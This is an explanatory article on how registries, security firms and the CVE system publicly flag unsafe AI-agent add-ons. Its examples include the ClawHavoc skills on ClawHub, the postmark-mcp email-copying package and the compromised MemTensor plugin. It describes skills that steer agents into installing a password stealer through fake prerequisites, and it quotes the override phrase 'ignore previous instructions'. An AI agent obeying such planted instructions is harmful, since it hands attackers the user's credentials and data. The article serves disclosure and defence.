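# Public naming of unsafe components in agent tool ecosystems

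## Agent tool registries and public warnings about what they list

An AI agent uses a language model to choose the steps of a task, and carries them out by running commands, calling online services and using other tools. Much of what an agent can do comes from add-ons that strangers write and list in public catalogues, called registries. Some of these add-ons steal passwords, some contain flaws that an attacker could exploit, and some take more access than their descriptions suggest. A registry, security firm or academic that discovers such an add-on has to decide whether to name it in public. Naming it lets people who installed it protect themselves, but the accusation may be wrong, and publishing it may lead to a lawsuit or help attackers.

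### Agents, skills, MCP servers and registries

The best-documented cases come from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can run shell commands, change files and send data over the network. According to *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a post by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, the damage from a bad add-on can therefore reach "basically your entire system" unless the user confines the agent.

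Most OpenClaw add-ons are skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts. The open Agent Skills format, first developed by Anthropic, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and directions in ordinary prose. At startup the agent loads only the names and descriptions. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the whole file and follows it, running any scripts the directions call for.

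An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. The protocol's documentation gives the example of planning a trip, in which one server searches for flights, another sends email, and the model determines when to call each.

A registry is a public catalogue of these components. ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, stores the skill files themselves, while the MCP Registry stores only entries that point to code hosted elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* gives the example of a weather server whose code is on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and explains that the MCP Registry leaves security scanning to npm and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. One component can therefore appear in several catalogues run by different operators, and a warning in one may not reach the others.

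Once installed, a skill can do whatever the agent can do. The agent runs under the user's account, so a command it takes from a skill's instructions has the same permissions as one the user typed. The operating system does not treat the skill as separate from the user, so it cannot block the skill's commands on that basis. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker does not need to break in, because the victim grants access by installing the skill. OpenClaw lets a user choose which skills each agent sees, but OpenClaw's *Skills* warns that this list does not restrict the agent's shell. Restricting the shell requires a sandbox (an isolated environment), a separate operating-system account or similar controls.

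### From upload to installation

To publish a skill on ClawHub, such as one that looks up share prices, the publisher signs in with a GitHub account that meets the registry's minimum age and runs one command, which uploads the skill's folder with a short name and a version number. ClawHub runs automated checks and creates a page showing the files, version history, download count and a summary of the scan. When a user runs a command to install the skill, OpenClaw copies the folder into the agent's workspace. At the next session, OpenClaw adds the skill's name and description to the standing text that the model reads before any request. When the user asks about a share price, perhaps a week later, the model opens the rest of the skill.

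Nothing in that sequence deletes the folder if ClawHub later takes down the listing. The registry also may not have a record of who has a copy. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the registry's command-line program may report an installation when the user is logged in, so that ClawHub can compute total install counts, but users can turn this reporting off.

### The ClawHavoc audit

In late January 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm Koi, began checking every skill on ClawHub with an OpenClaw agent. On 1 February, Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious, about 12% of the catalogue. Yomtov validated each finding. Of the malicious skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

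The campaign's skills posed as wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, finance tools and updaters. Twenty-nine of them used the name ClawHub or variations on it, to catch people who mistyped. In professional-looking documentation, under a heading such as "Prerequisites", the attackers told users to install a helper program before the skill would work. Windows users got a password-protected ZIP archive, which antivirus scanners could not look inside. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site into the terminal. The command contained encoded instructions that fetched Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to remote servers.

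Ordinary scanning missed skills built this way because they contained almost no code. VirusTotal examined one of the fake finance skills, found that no antivirus engine flagged the file, and concluded that "the malware is the workflow". *MalSkillBench* (2026) later collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a fake prerequisite in 86% of them.

Koi's post gives the names of all 341 skills, fingerprints of the malware files, the addresses of the attackers' servers and the decoded attack commands. Koi also released Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's database before or after installation, and gave ClawHub the full list for removal. The list does not identify the ClawHub accounts behind the skills, but VirusTotal named the account hightower6eu and reported that its automated analysis had judged all 314 of the account's skills it had examined to be malicious. OpenSourceMalware's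 *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) attributed 354 skills to the same account, and *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy's response team, Antiy CERT, attributed 677. Neither VirusTotal nor OpenSourceMalware records any reply from the account's holder. The totals differ partly because each team examined a different period of the registry's history.

ClawHub's first response was incomplete. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, added a button for reporting skills and a feature that automatically hid skills after several reports. On 3 February the project announced that it had manually removed the skills in question. Two days later, Antiy CERT could still access 60 malicious skills from one account, which had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. ClawHub then began scanning uploads with VirusTotal. But OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External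 Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* found that skills deleted from ClawHub remained in a public copy of the catalogue on GitHub, and that people who cloned that copy received them.

The campaign resumed within days. OpenSourceMalware identified 40 new skills from two accounts. These skills also required a helper program, but the attackers had moved the malicious command to a convincing imitation of an OpenClaw website. Scans of the skill files themselves found nothing malicious. On 16 February Koi raised its own count to 824, in a registry that had grown past 10,700 skills. The new finds included fake security scanners. In May Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks (which now sells Koi's product), found two skills for stock traders that used the same lure with a new server. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them. After Unit 42's report, OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted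 the skills.

The attackers could easily return to the registry. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. A warning that names a skill or an account therefore goes out of date quickly against such attackers, who changed names far more than they changed the lure.

### The parts of a public finding

A public negative finding is a published statement that an identified component is unsafe in a stated way. It has six parts, whose contents differ between two of the reports on ClawHub. Unit 42, for example, found that a skill called omnicogg installs Atomic Stealer.

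| Part | Koi on the 341 skills | Unit 42 on omnicogg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker | A security firm that sells protection | A security firm that sells protection |
| Component and version | Short names only, with no publisher or version | Skill name and file fingerprint, publisher redacted |
| Claim | Malicious | Malicious, with padding to evade scanners |
| Evidence | Decoded commands and malware analysis for the main patterns | The file's contents, the server it contacts, the scanners' verdicts |
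| Audience | Users, security teams, ClawHub | Users, security teams, ClawHub |
| Consequence | Clawdex flags the skills; ClawHub gets the list for removal | Account ban and deletion |

A warning can easily fail to specify which component it means. ClawHub's current commands tell skills apart by owner as well as short name, and some of the names on Koi's list are as general as "updater" and "base-agent". An honest publisher could later use such a name under another account, and that skill would match the list. A file fingerprint avoids this because any change to the file changes the fingerprint, but for the same reason it won't match the attacker's next version.

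A finding does not automatically lead to action. Unit 42 notes that JFrog, another security firm, had disclosed omnicogg in March. In mid-May anyone could still download it, and VirusTotal rated the listing clean.

### Five forms of finding

Public findings about agent components take five main forms, which differ mostly in who speaks and whom they reach.

An advisory is a notice of a risk or flaw, addressed to people who may need to act. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, issued one in 2026 titled *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*. It reported other people's discovery and explained the trick with the fake helper program. An advisory does not have to accuse anyone. For example, OpenClaw's policy is to publish notices of flaws in its own software when users have to update it, and such flaws are usually honest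 mistakes.

People see a label on a listing when they are deciding whether to install. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists ClawHub's labels as Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. Each label reduces the claim and its evidence to one word, with the scan details a click away. Someone who has already installed a skill will see its label only by returning to the page or asking OpenClaw to verify the skill again.

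ClawHavoc made the security firm's report a familiar kind of public warning. Such a report contains far more evidence than a label, enough for another analyst to check the claim. But the firms that publish these reports also have something to sell. Koi's post ends by inviting readers to talk to the company, and Unit 42 and Antiy CERT both recommend their own products in their reports. The decoded commands are still real, but these firms gain from a high count and an alarming tone, so the evidence deserves more weight than the total.

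A removal record is an entry that a registry keeps after removing a component, stating what it removed and why. ClawHub's public data includes few such records. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills in an April 2026 copy of the registry. A follow-up check through ClawHub's public interface on 15 July could identify only 23 of them, 19 labelled malicious and four labelled suspicious. A user who had installed one of the other 604 in April would have found no warning about it through that interface.

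Research datasets mainly serve other researchers. They can hold better evidence than any label, but few people who install skills will open one. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, ran the 4,287 suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, and confirmed 157 as malicious. They reported these to the registries, which removed all 157, and published the dataset so others could test detectors on it.

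### Naming, blocking, removing and counting

Registries and researchers can also act on a bad component without publishing a finding. Blocking a release stops downloads, but on ClawHub the release may also disappear from the public catalogue while staying visible on its publisher's private dashboard. The suspected publisher can then find out about the block when people who installed the skill may not.

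Removing an entry is a stronger step, but it can also happen without public notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so a missing entry alone doesn't show whether the server stole data or stopped working.

When a report publishes only statistics, the public learns about the registry but not which components are unsafe. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that ClawHub's three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. This is a strong reason not to trust a single scanner, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about a particular skill.

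Some public warnings include only part of the findings. Unit 42 names skills but redacts their publishers. *Technical Report* (2026), an audit that confirmed 76 malicious skills, documents many of them but omits some because they were still active or contained sensitive information.

### What naming costs, and what silence costs

The first risk of public naming is listing a component by mistake. When *MalSkills* (2026) ran an automated detector over seven registries, the detector flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400. Publishing the raw output would have put 220 unconfirmed skills on a malware list. Careful reports also make mistakes. OpenSourceMalware's list of affected skills includes one that it marks as "potentially legitimate", from an account it otherwise accuses, and anyone who copies the list into a blocking tool will block that skill too.

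Publicly naming a component as malicious also carries legal risk. The label makes a claim about the maker's intentions, and a publisher with a business to protect may sue. Even a true finding can be expensive to defend. Koi has faced a lawsuit.

Publishing a finding can also help people who want to do harm, an effect called attacker uplift. Koi printed working attack commands and noted that one of the attackers' servers was still live. Published detection methods also show attackers what to avoid. OpenSourceMalware describes the move to an outside website as an adaptation to scanning, but the attackers could have learned about the scanner from ClawHub's own pages rather than from a firm's report. ClawHavoc is therefore weak evidence that naming the skills helped them.

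These drawbacks must be weighed against the harm to people who already have the component, since removing a listing protects only future users. Unit 42 describes early skills that scheduled a recurring task on the computer, which maintained the connection to the attacker after the user deleted the skill. Attackers can also keep using stolen passwords and keys until their owner changes them. Antiy CERT advised OpenClaw users to review recent downloads, delete the malicious skills and replace every related password and token, but users cannot do this without knowing which skills were malicious. The number of people affected is unclear. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's skills, but attackers in this campaign inflated download figures, and not every download leads to an installation.

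OpenClaw already applies this reasoning to ClawHub's own failures. It keeps flaws in the hosted service private by default but discloses them when users need to act. Its examples include malicious content that reached users through a platform failure and incidents that require users to change their passwords.

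## Vulnerable, malicious, unwanted and risky components

The ClawHavoc skills were easy to classify because they installed a password stealer, but many other components are harder. Someone who calls a component unsafe may mean that its publisher made a mistake, intended to cause harm, broke a registry's rules or built a powerful tool that works as promised. Each claim needs different evidence, and a publisher who would accept one could reasonably be furious about another.

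### Four findings and their evidence

| Finding | Claim | What would prove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | The component contains a flaw that someone else could exploit | A demonstration, on a named version, that an attacker can make the component do something it should prevent |
| Malicious | Someone built or altered the component to harm its user or others | Harmful behaviour with no honest function, plus concealment or other evidence of purpose |
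| Unwanted or policy-violating | The component openly does something that the registry refuses to carry | The text of the rule, and the description or code that breaks it |
| Risky by design | The component works as described but has broad powers | A list of those powers, and the place where the publisher discloses them |

A vulnerability exists only where an attacker can get past some limit. *GHSA-p2fh-f5fc-44hr* (2026), an entry in GitLab's advisory database, describes such a flaw in OpenClaw itself. A feature that loads documents into a wiki was supposed to read only from approved sources, but a caller with write permission could make it read any file on the computer. The advisory covers only that feature and configuration. OpenClaw trusts plugins that the user has installed, so a plugin that reads private files is not necessarily exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw.

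Analysts usually have to infer malice from a component's code, because publishers seldom admit it. A script that sends saved passwords to an unexplained server is strong evidence, particularly if the publisher also disguised the script. Access to passwords alone is much weaker evidence, because a password manager needs it too.

How to judge a component that is risky by design depends on disclosure. OpenClaw's *MemVault* (2026), a security audit of a plugin that gives agents long-term memory, concluded that the plugin appeared to do what it claimed, but warned that this could mean uploading conversations and memory files, including archives of deleted sessions. Someone who wants cloud memory may accept those uploads, but they would be evidence of malice if the publisher had hidden them.

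Only the word "malicious" necessarily alleges bad intent. Honest programmers often write exploitable code, a publisher may break a rule without having read it, and a backup tool has to read every file to do its job. A publisher could also plant a flaw on purpose, but anyone who claims this needs further evidence.

One component can have several of these problems at once. ClawHub's *Stealth Browser* audit reports that the skill openly tries to get past websites' bot defences, and that a specially written web address could make it run commands on the user's computer. Fixing the command flaw would not settle whether ClawHub should carry the skill. The audit does not prove that the flaw exists, since ClawHub's automated reviewer reads a skill's files without running them.

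### Potentially unwanted applications

Antivirus companies had to distinguish harmful software from merely unwelcome software long before agent registries existed. They often call the unwelcome kind a potentially unwanted program, or PUP. Microsoft uses the term "potentially unwanted application" (PUA). It defines malware as code that compromises the user's security, and states that "PUAs aren't considered malware". A program can count as a PUA if, for example, it inserts advertisements into web pages or offers to install unrelated software.

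Two of Microsoft's PUA categories, torrent software and cryptocurrency miners, apply only to business customers. The same torrent program can therefore be classed as unwanted on an office computer but not on a home one. The label reflects a judgement about what belongs on a particular computer, much as a registry's rules reflect a judgement about what belongs in its catalogue.

Microsoft has a separate category for vulnerable software and acknowledges that the flaws may be unintentional. It also distinguishes PUAs from "unwanted software", which takes away the user's choice or control, for instance by hiding that it is active or reinstalling itself without permission. Because such conduct is often deceptive, "unwanted" in Microsoft's sense can be a more serious charge than the policy finding in the table, which covers only open behaviour. None of Microsoft's categories fits software that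 is merely powerful, which agent registries routinely have to describe.

Microsoft's PUA category "poor industry reputation" lets it label a program because trusted security companies already detect it. Registries should avoid copying this basis for labelling, because one company's doubtful flag can become another's evidence, and the publisher may not be able to find out what behaviour to correct.

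The choice of label has consequences in court as well, where software makers have sued over both "malicious" and "potentially unwanted program".

### The published ClawHub cases

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes several real skills that are hard to label. Koc, Rivera and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the OpenClaw Foundation and at NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners that ClawHub uses, so they are commenting on their own systems. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, scores a skill's risk based on its instructions and declared capabilities. A language model then weighs the results of several scanners and information about where the skill came from, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

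The paper names the skills only to illustrate these categories and attributes no wrongdoing to their publishers. It also asks others not to present the automated verdicts as settled findings of malice. It includes no replies from the publishers.

The skill scald/granola copies meeting notes from the note-taking app Granola to the user's computer, using a login token that Granola's desktop app has already stored. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub's verdict was clean. Both results can be right because the skill is risky by design. It handles private meetings and a login token, but openly and for the purpose the user installed it for. Koc and colleagues take the same view of 4xiomdev/whoop-central, which handles biometric data and also received a score of 100 and a clean verdict.

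ClawHub's verdict on the Granola skill has changed over time. One copy of the listing, ClawHub's *Granola Meeting Transcripts*, marks version 1.0.0 as suspicious with medium confidence, partly because the skill's metadata did not declare the file that holds the login token. On 10 May 2026 ClawHub labelled the skill "Review" while noting that it "transparently syncs" the transcripts. ClawHub rated it clean by the end of that month, when Koc and colleagues took their snapshot of the registry. The main concern seems to have been disclosure rather than theft. ClawHub also displays a VirusTotal analysis that found no evidence that data went anywhere except Granola's own server and the user's computer.

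ClawHub rated gumadeiras/roku, a skill for controlling Roku television devices, as suspicious, even though its publisher is a known OpenClaw maintainer and Koc and colleagues consider the skill genuine. The skill could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram and a local pipe (a channel between programs on one computer), and the publisher had not fully disclosed these routes or made clear who could use them.

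The Roku skill does not yet fit any of the four definitions. It cannot count as risky by design without proper disclosure. It may be vulnerable, but proving that would require showing that an outsider could send it a command. Koc and colleagues attribute the flag to a mismatch in disclosure, not to malice, and define the suspicious verdict as a reason to review a skill before trusting it. The publisher could probably resolve the matter by documenting the extra routes and restricting access to them.

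ClawHub classified pkiv/browse, a skill that automates a web browser, as malicious, a label that is difficult to defend on the published evidence. According to Koc and colleagues, the publisher openly promotes the skill as a way to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection with stealth browsers and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes. They accept that the person who installs the skill need not be the victim, and compare the verdict to the way security firms treat hacking tools and potentially unwanted applications. Because the publisher did not hide the behaviour and Koc and colleagues identify no harm to the user, the verdict is a policy finding. A registry can still reasonably refuse to carry such a skill.

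The comparison with antivirus practice doesn't justify the word "malicious" either. Microsoft counts hacking tools as malware, but defines them as tools that can give someone unauthorised access to the user's device. Its PUA category for evasion software covers programs that hide from security products, with no mention of programs that hide from websites.

A defender of the verdict could argue that a component built to harm others is also malicious, and that this skill harms website owners. That definition is reasonable, but applying it here requires evidence that the skill's purpose is abuse, because a company may want a stealth browser to test its own site's defences.

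Other catalogues advertise the same features. Anthropic's *Stagehand*, a listing in the company's plugin directory, describes a browser tool with "anti-bot stealth, automatic CAPTCHA solving, and residential proxies". The tool runs on a service called Browserbase. The pkiv/browse skill also teaches agents to use Browserbase, judging by Playbooks' *browse skill*, a copy in another catalogue.

ClawHub's labels for stealth browsers also vary. ClawHub's *stealthy-auto-browse* (2026) shows a "Pass" for a skill whose purpose is to get past protections such as Cloudflare's. In another audit of a stealth browser, ClawHub raised a critical finding about misuse, although all 67 security vendors that checked the skill through VirusTotal considered it clean. More antivirus engines would not have settled the dispute, which is about what ClawHub should allow.

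VirusTotal reported a detection in the skill oliveskin/agent-tinman, but ClawHub rated it only as suspicious, pending human review. The skill also contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions", which attackers use to make a model abandon its task. The phrase is an attack if the skill directs it at the user's agent, but harmless if the skill quotes it as an example. Until a reviewer has read the context, a registry can accurately report the detection and the phrase, but not that the skill is malicious.

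### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi found that the package was clean through version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at an outside domain. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found no other notable change in the code.

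Postmark said it was not involved and that the package had impersonated it. According to Koi, the publisher took code from Postmark's official repository and released it on npm under the same name.

The evidence about the code is strong. Snyk published the whole file, so anyone could find the line, and an email tool has no legitimate reason to send a stranger copies of its users' password resets and invoices. The evidence for several other parts of the story is weaker.

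The postmark-mcp package was clean for only about two days. Snyk dates its first release to 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16, the malicious one, to 17 September. Koi, however, described a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, and warned that a package can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious.

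The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. ThaiCERT reported just over 1,643 downloads in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeated the estimate of 300 organisations but based it on 15,000 users, although 20% of 15,000 is 3,000. None of these figures is a count of people whose email the package copied.

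Firms also disagreed about who was responsible. Koi blamed the developer and speculated about money troubles, while NopalCyber, another security firm, stated that someone had compromised the publisher's account. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package. Koi took this as an attempt to erase the evidence, but an honest developer who had just learned of a break-in might also delete the package. Koi's version seems more likely because the domain that received the emails looked like another of the developer's projects, but this does not prove it.

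A warning about the package did not have to settle that question. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of unsafe open-source packages, states that the package "turned malicious in v1.0.16" and sends email data out by blind copy. This gives users enough to act on without making any claim about the developer's motives. Snyk went further by publishing the name in the code's author field and the npm account, and it advised readers to consider removing the account's 31 other packages in case one of them was backdoored next. The advice may have been sensible, but it cast suspicion on packages in which Snyk had reported no harmful code.

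### Malicious versions from an honest publisher

The attack on MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents, shows why a warning should distinguish the compromised version from its publisher. In September 2026, attackers hid a program that steals credentials in MemTensor's OpenClaw plugin. Zanki reported the incident for the security firm Socket in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) combined Socket's findings with those of three other firms, all of which treated the plugin as a legitimate product under attack.

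The hidden program ran when the agent's gateway started and whenever the plugin recalled a memory. It looked for passwords, cloud keys and the tokens that developers use to publish packages. SafeDep, one of the four firms, found that the attackers had obtained MemTensor's publishing tokens by submitting changes that made the company's automated release system reveal them.

In this case, the affected versions are malicious, but the malicious intent was the attackers', and MemTensor is a victim. If SafeDep is right, MemTensor's release system was also vulnerable, which is a criticism of the company's security, not its honesty. A warning that called MemTensor a malicious publisher would be false, even if its analysis of the code were accurate.

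The list of affected versions also matters. Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of MemTensor's plugin were malicious, but 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. OSV's entry for postmark-mcp lists 1.0.16 as the version where the malicious code began. A similar entry for MemTensor's plugin, starting at 0.1.21 with no end point, would wrongly include the two clean releases and any later repaired one.

The Hacker News could be fair to MemTensor without softening its warning about the code. The malicious npm versions were still available for download when it published its article. The article advised users to return to version 0.1.20, replace any exposed passwords and keys, and block the attackers' domain.

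### Whether an advisory accuses anyone

Koc and colleagues write that "Advisories are not accusations". They point out that an advisory describes what a component can do, such as read a login token. Useful components often need such powers, so having them is not evidence of bad intent. ClawHub also has a separate verdict for malicious skills, so someone who issues an advisory without that verdict is not accusing anyone.

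This is a sound account of what an advisory means, and the Granola skill illustrates it well. But people's reactions to a flag can hurt publishers, whatever its author meant. Many users will see a warning and leave without reading the explanation. Koc and colleagues did not test how users understood ClawHub's labels, but they cite research in which engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings. Frequent flags may therefore also teach people to disregard them.

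ClawHub's design has sometimes made a skill look worse than ClawHub's own review found it to be. At the top of the listing for Ursul's *Telegram*, a skill that connects agents to the messaging service, a banner stated that ClawHub's security system had flagged the skill as suspicious. That rating came from VirusTotal. ClawHub's own review, further down the page, rated the skill benign with high confidence.

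The objection is stronger when software does the blocking, because a program that acts on a one-word status doesn't use the explanation. Microsoft tells consumers that PUAs are not malware, and that Windows can warn them and let them decide whether to proceed. But ITPro's *Windows 10 to start blocking potentially unwanted apps by default* reported that Microsoft was turning on PUA blocking for users who previously had to opt in. When Windows blocks a program, its publisher loses the installation whether the program is labelled a PUA or malware.

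Careful wording and visible evidence can keep an advisory from becoming an accusation. ClawHub has used two different banners for *Browserbase Persist with captcha*, a skill that manages browser sessions. On one copy of the page, the banner's heading is "suspicious patterns detected". On another, ClawHub recommends a review because the skill has "sensitive or high-impact capabilities". The second wording is better because it describes the skill and suggests what to do, while "suspicious" hints at guilt. The audit label on the page with the second banner still reads "Suspicious", though.

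An audit of XMemo, another plugin that stores an agent's memories in the cloud, is more consistent. OpenClaw states that the plugin's access to cloud memories and shared credentials is "disclosed and consistent with its purpose". It recommends using a credential with narrow permissions and leaving automatic capture off unless the user wants it. A publisher could hardly call this an accusation, and users learn more from it than from a red label.

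A publisher can also dispute specific evidence much more easily than the label "suspicious". OpenClaw has released ClawScan, the program that combines the scanners' results, with a saved configuration that matches the one ClawHub runs. A publisher can therefore repeat the check and point to a finding that is wrong about the code.

The reply therefore works for people who read the page, as long as the headline matches the evidence below it, but not for software that reads only the status. For a blocking tool to treat the Roku controller differently from a password stealer, the registry has to publish the type of finding in machine-readable form, and the tool's developer has to use it.

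## How the CVE system names vulnerable software

Agent registries can model their machine-readable warnings on those of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which has published them for software flaws since 1999. It gives each publicly known flaw a number, such as CVE-2025-6514, and a record that names the affected software. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Software companies, scanners and government agencies use the same numbers, so an administrator who reads about a flaw in the news can check whether it affects a particular system.

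A CVE record is a claim that a product has a flaw, and it does not cover the maker's intentions. This makes it a good model for many warnings about agent components, but it also means that the password-stealing skills in the ClawHavoc campaign could not have had CVE records.

### From private report to public record

The process usually starts when someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately. The CVE Program does not require this step or set a deadline for a fix.

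A few hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign CVE numbers. They include software companies, open-source projects, security firms and national response teams. Each may assign numbers only within a published scope, such as its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026, give the first chance to assign a number to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the software's maker.

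An authority with reasonable evidence of a flaw can reserve a CVE number before anyone publishes details, so the maker and the finder can both use it in their announcements. After disclosing the number, the authority should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72 hours. If the flaw never becomes public, the authority must reject the number.

Each CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type of flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source other than the record itself. The description may not contain advertising, and it may not credit any person, company or tool. Credits can go in a separate field.

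A CVE record doesn't have to include a severity score, but most users expect one. The score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Someone answers fixed questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. If a record has no score, another organisation often adds one, which is called enrichment. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, did this for years, and CISA now does much of it.

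A flaw's CVSS score can matter more to users than its CVE record. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the internet data transfer program and library curl, explained that many scanners raise an alert for any flaw above a chosen score. Some companies are contractually required to deal with such alerts within a set number of days.

### When the maintainer refuses or does not answer

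A maker that judges flaws in its own product has a reason not to find any. The CVE rules guard against this most firmly when the flaw is already public. If the maker's numbering authority declines to assign a number, or does not reply within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of authorities. A Root that finds a vulnerability must direct another authority to assign a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. The other authority may be an authority of last resort, a role that MITRE fills for its part of the programme.

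While the flaw is private, the maker has more control. If it decides no vulnerability exists, the person who reported the flaw has to open a formal dispute. If it accepts the flaw but won't assign a number, the reporter can ask an authority of last resort to assign one. The reporter could also publish the details, which would trigger the 72-hour limit, so a maker that stalls gives researchers a reason to go public.

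Most people who publish a skill or a small MCP server are probably not CVE numbering authorities, so other organisations will assign the CVE numbers for flaws in their work. Those organisations should make a good-faith effort to notify the publisher but are not required to, and an authority of last resort may skip this step to save resources. A hobbyist could therefore first learn of a CVE record from a user.

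A CVE numbering authority that cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability should lean towards assigning a number, so that people can identify and discuss the issue. This is reasonable as long as readers treat the number as a label for discussion, but many treat it as proof that the issue is a vulnerability.

### The flaw in mcp-remote

The open-source program mcp-remote connects agent applications such as Claude Desktop to MCP servers on other machines. On 9 July 2025, the security firm JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in it in the post *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote*. If a user connected to an untrusted server through mcp-remote, whoever controlled that server could run commands on the user's computer. In a press release the same day, JFrog warned of "complete system compromise". Nobody appears to have disputed the finding.

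The flaw's number is CVE-2025-6514. GitLab's *Advisory Database* lists every version from 0.0.5 up to, but not including, 0.1.16 as affected, and advises users to upgrade. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* also links to the code change that fixed the flaw, so programmers can check what the maintainer repaired.

JFrog gave the flaw in mcp-remote a score of 9.6. According to the scoring inputs in Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514*, the attack was easy, worked over a network without an account, and could do serious damage beyond mcp-remote. Only the need for the victim to take some action, in this case connecting to the server, lowered the score.

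Users can learn from these entries what to check and what to install, and they don't suggest that the maintainer was dishonest. The number has also stayed useful. On 1 November 2026, almost sixteen months after the disclosure, someone posted advice to check agents' configuration files for old versions. The post was picked up by Intruder, a security company that tracks online discussion of CVEs.

NVD marks the mcp-remote entry "Deferred", its status for records it isn't prioritising for enrichment, so the 9.6 severity score comes from the firm that found the flaw, which sells security products. OSV lists the affected code at punkpeye/mcp-remote on GitHub but the fix at geelen/mcp-remote. A person would probably guess that these are the same project, but a program looking for an exact match could miss the connection.

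### Disputed and rejected records

Anyone who disagrees with a record can dispute it. If the numbering authority agrees that the record should not exist, for instance because there was no vulnerability or two numbers cover the same flaw, it can reject the record but must explain why. A milder option is the "disputed" tag, which keeps the record public and adds an account of the disagreement. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast. Members of the programme must show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record, but the rules do not bind others who copy the data.

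The CVE Program (2022) set out an appeals process in its first dispute policy. The objector sends written reasons to the numbering authority, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally five more to decide. Either side can then appeal to the Root, to the top-level Root above it, and finally to a Council of Roots, which may decline the case. Under the policy, a patch does not prove that a bug was a vulnerability, since maintainers fix harmless bugs too. VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates the second version of the policy to July 2025.

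Some appeals go against the vendor. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a software vendor's disagreement with another numbering authority about a researcher's report. MITRE put the two in contact, and the authority that had challenged the vendor eventually published the record.

In *All American CVE Rejects*, the security firm runZero counted 31,103 records for 2023, of which 126, about 0.4%, carried the disputed tag at the time. Authorities had rejected another 603, but 517 of those had never been public. The low dispute rate is only weak evidence that the records are accurate, because a maintainer has to know about a bad record and have the patience to fight it.

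### Three disputes over curl

In July 2019 someone told the curl team that an enormous value for curl's retry delay caused an integer overflow. The team judged this an ordinary bug and fixed it two days later. On 22 August 2023 an anonymous person obtained a CVE record for the same bug, CVE-2020-19909, and NVD scored it 9.8 out of 10. The team learned of the record three days later from a message on its mailing list, as Stenberg recounted in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023).

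MITRE refused to reject the CVE record for curl because it saw "a valid weakness" that could make curl repeat requests far too often, but it tagged the record as disputed and added a note giving both views. curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) still lists no version as affected. NVD told Stenberg that its policy is to represent the worst case when information is sparse, then lowered its score from 9.8 to 3.3. Its revised assessment was that an attacker would need access to the computer and an account on it, could not read or change any data, and could at most cause a minor disruption.

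MITRE's decision is defensible, because anyone reading the record can see that the curl project objects. NVD's original score is much harder to defend. NVD's policy was to assign the highest severity when information was missing, and it corrected the score only after a maintainer noticed and complained.

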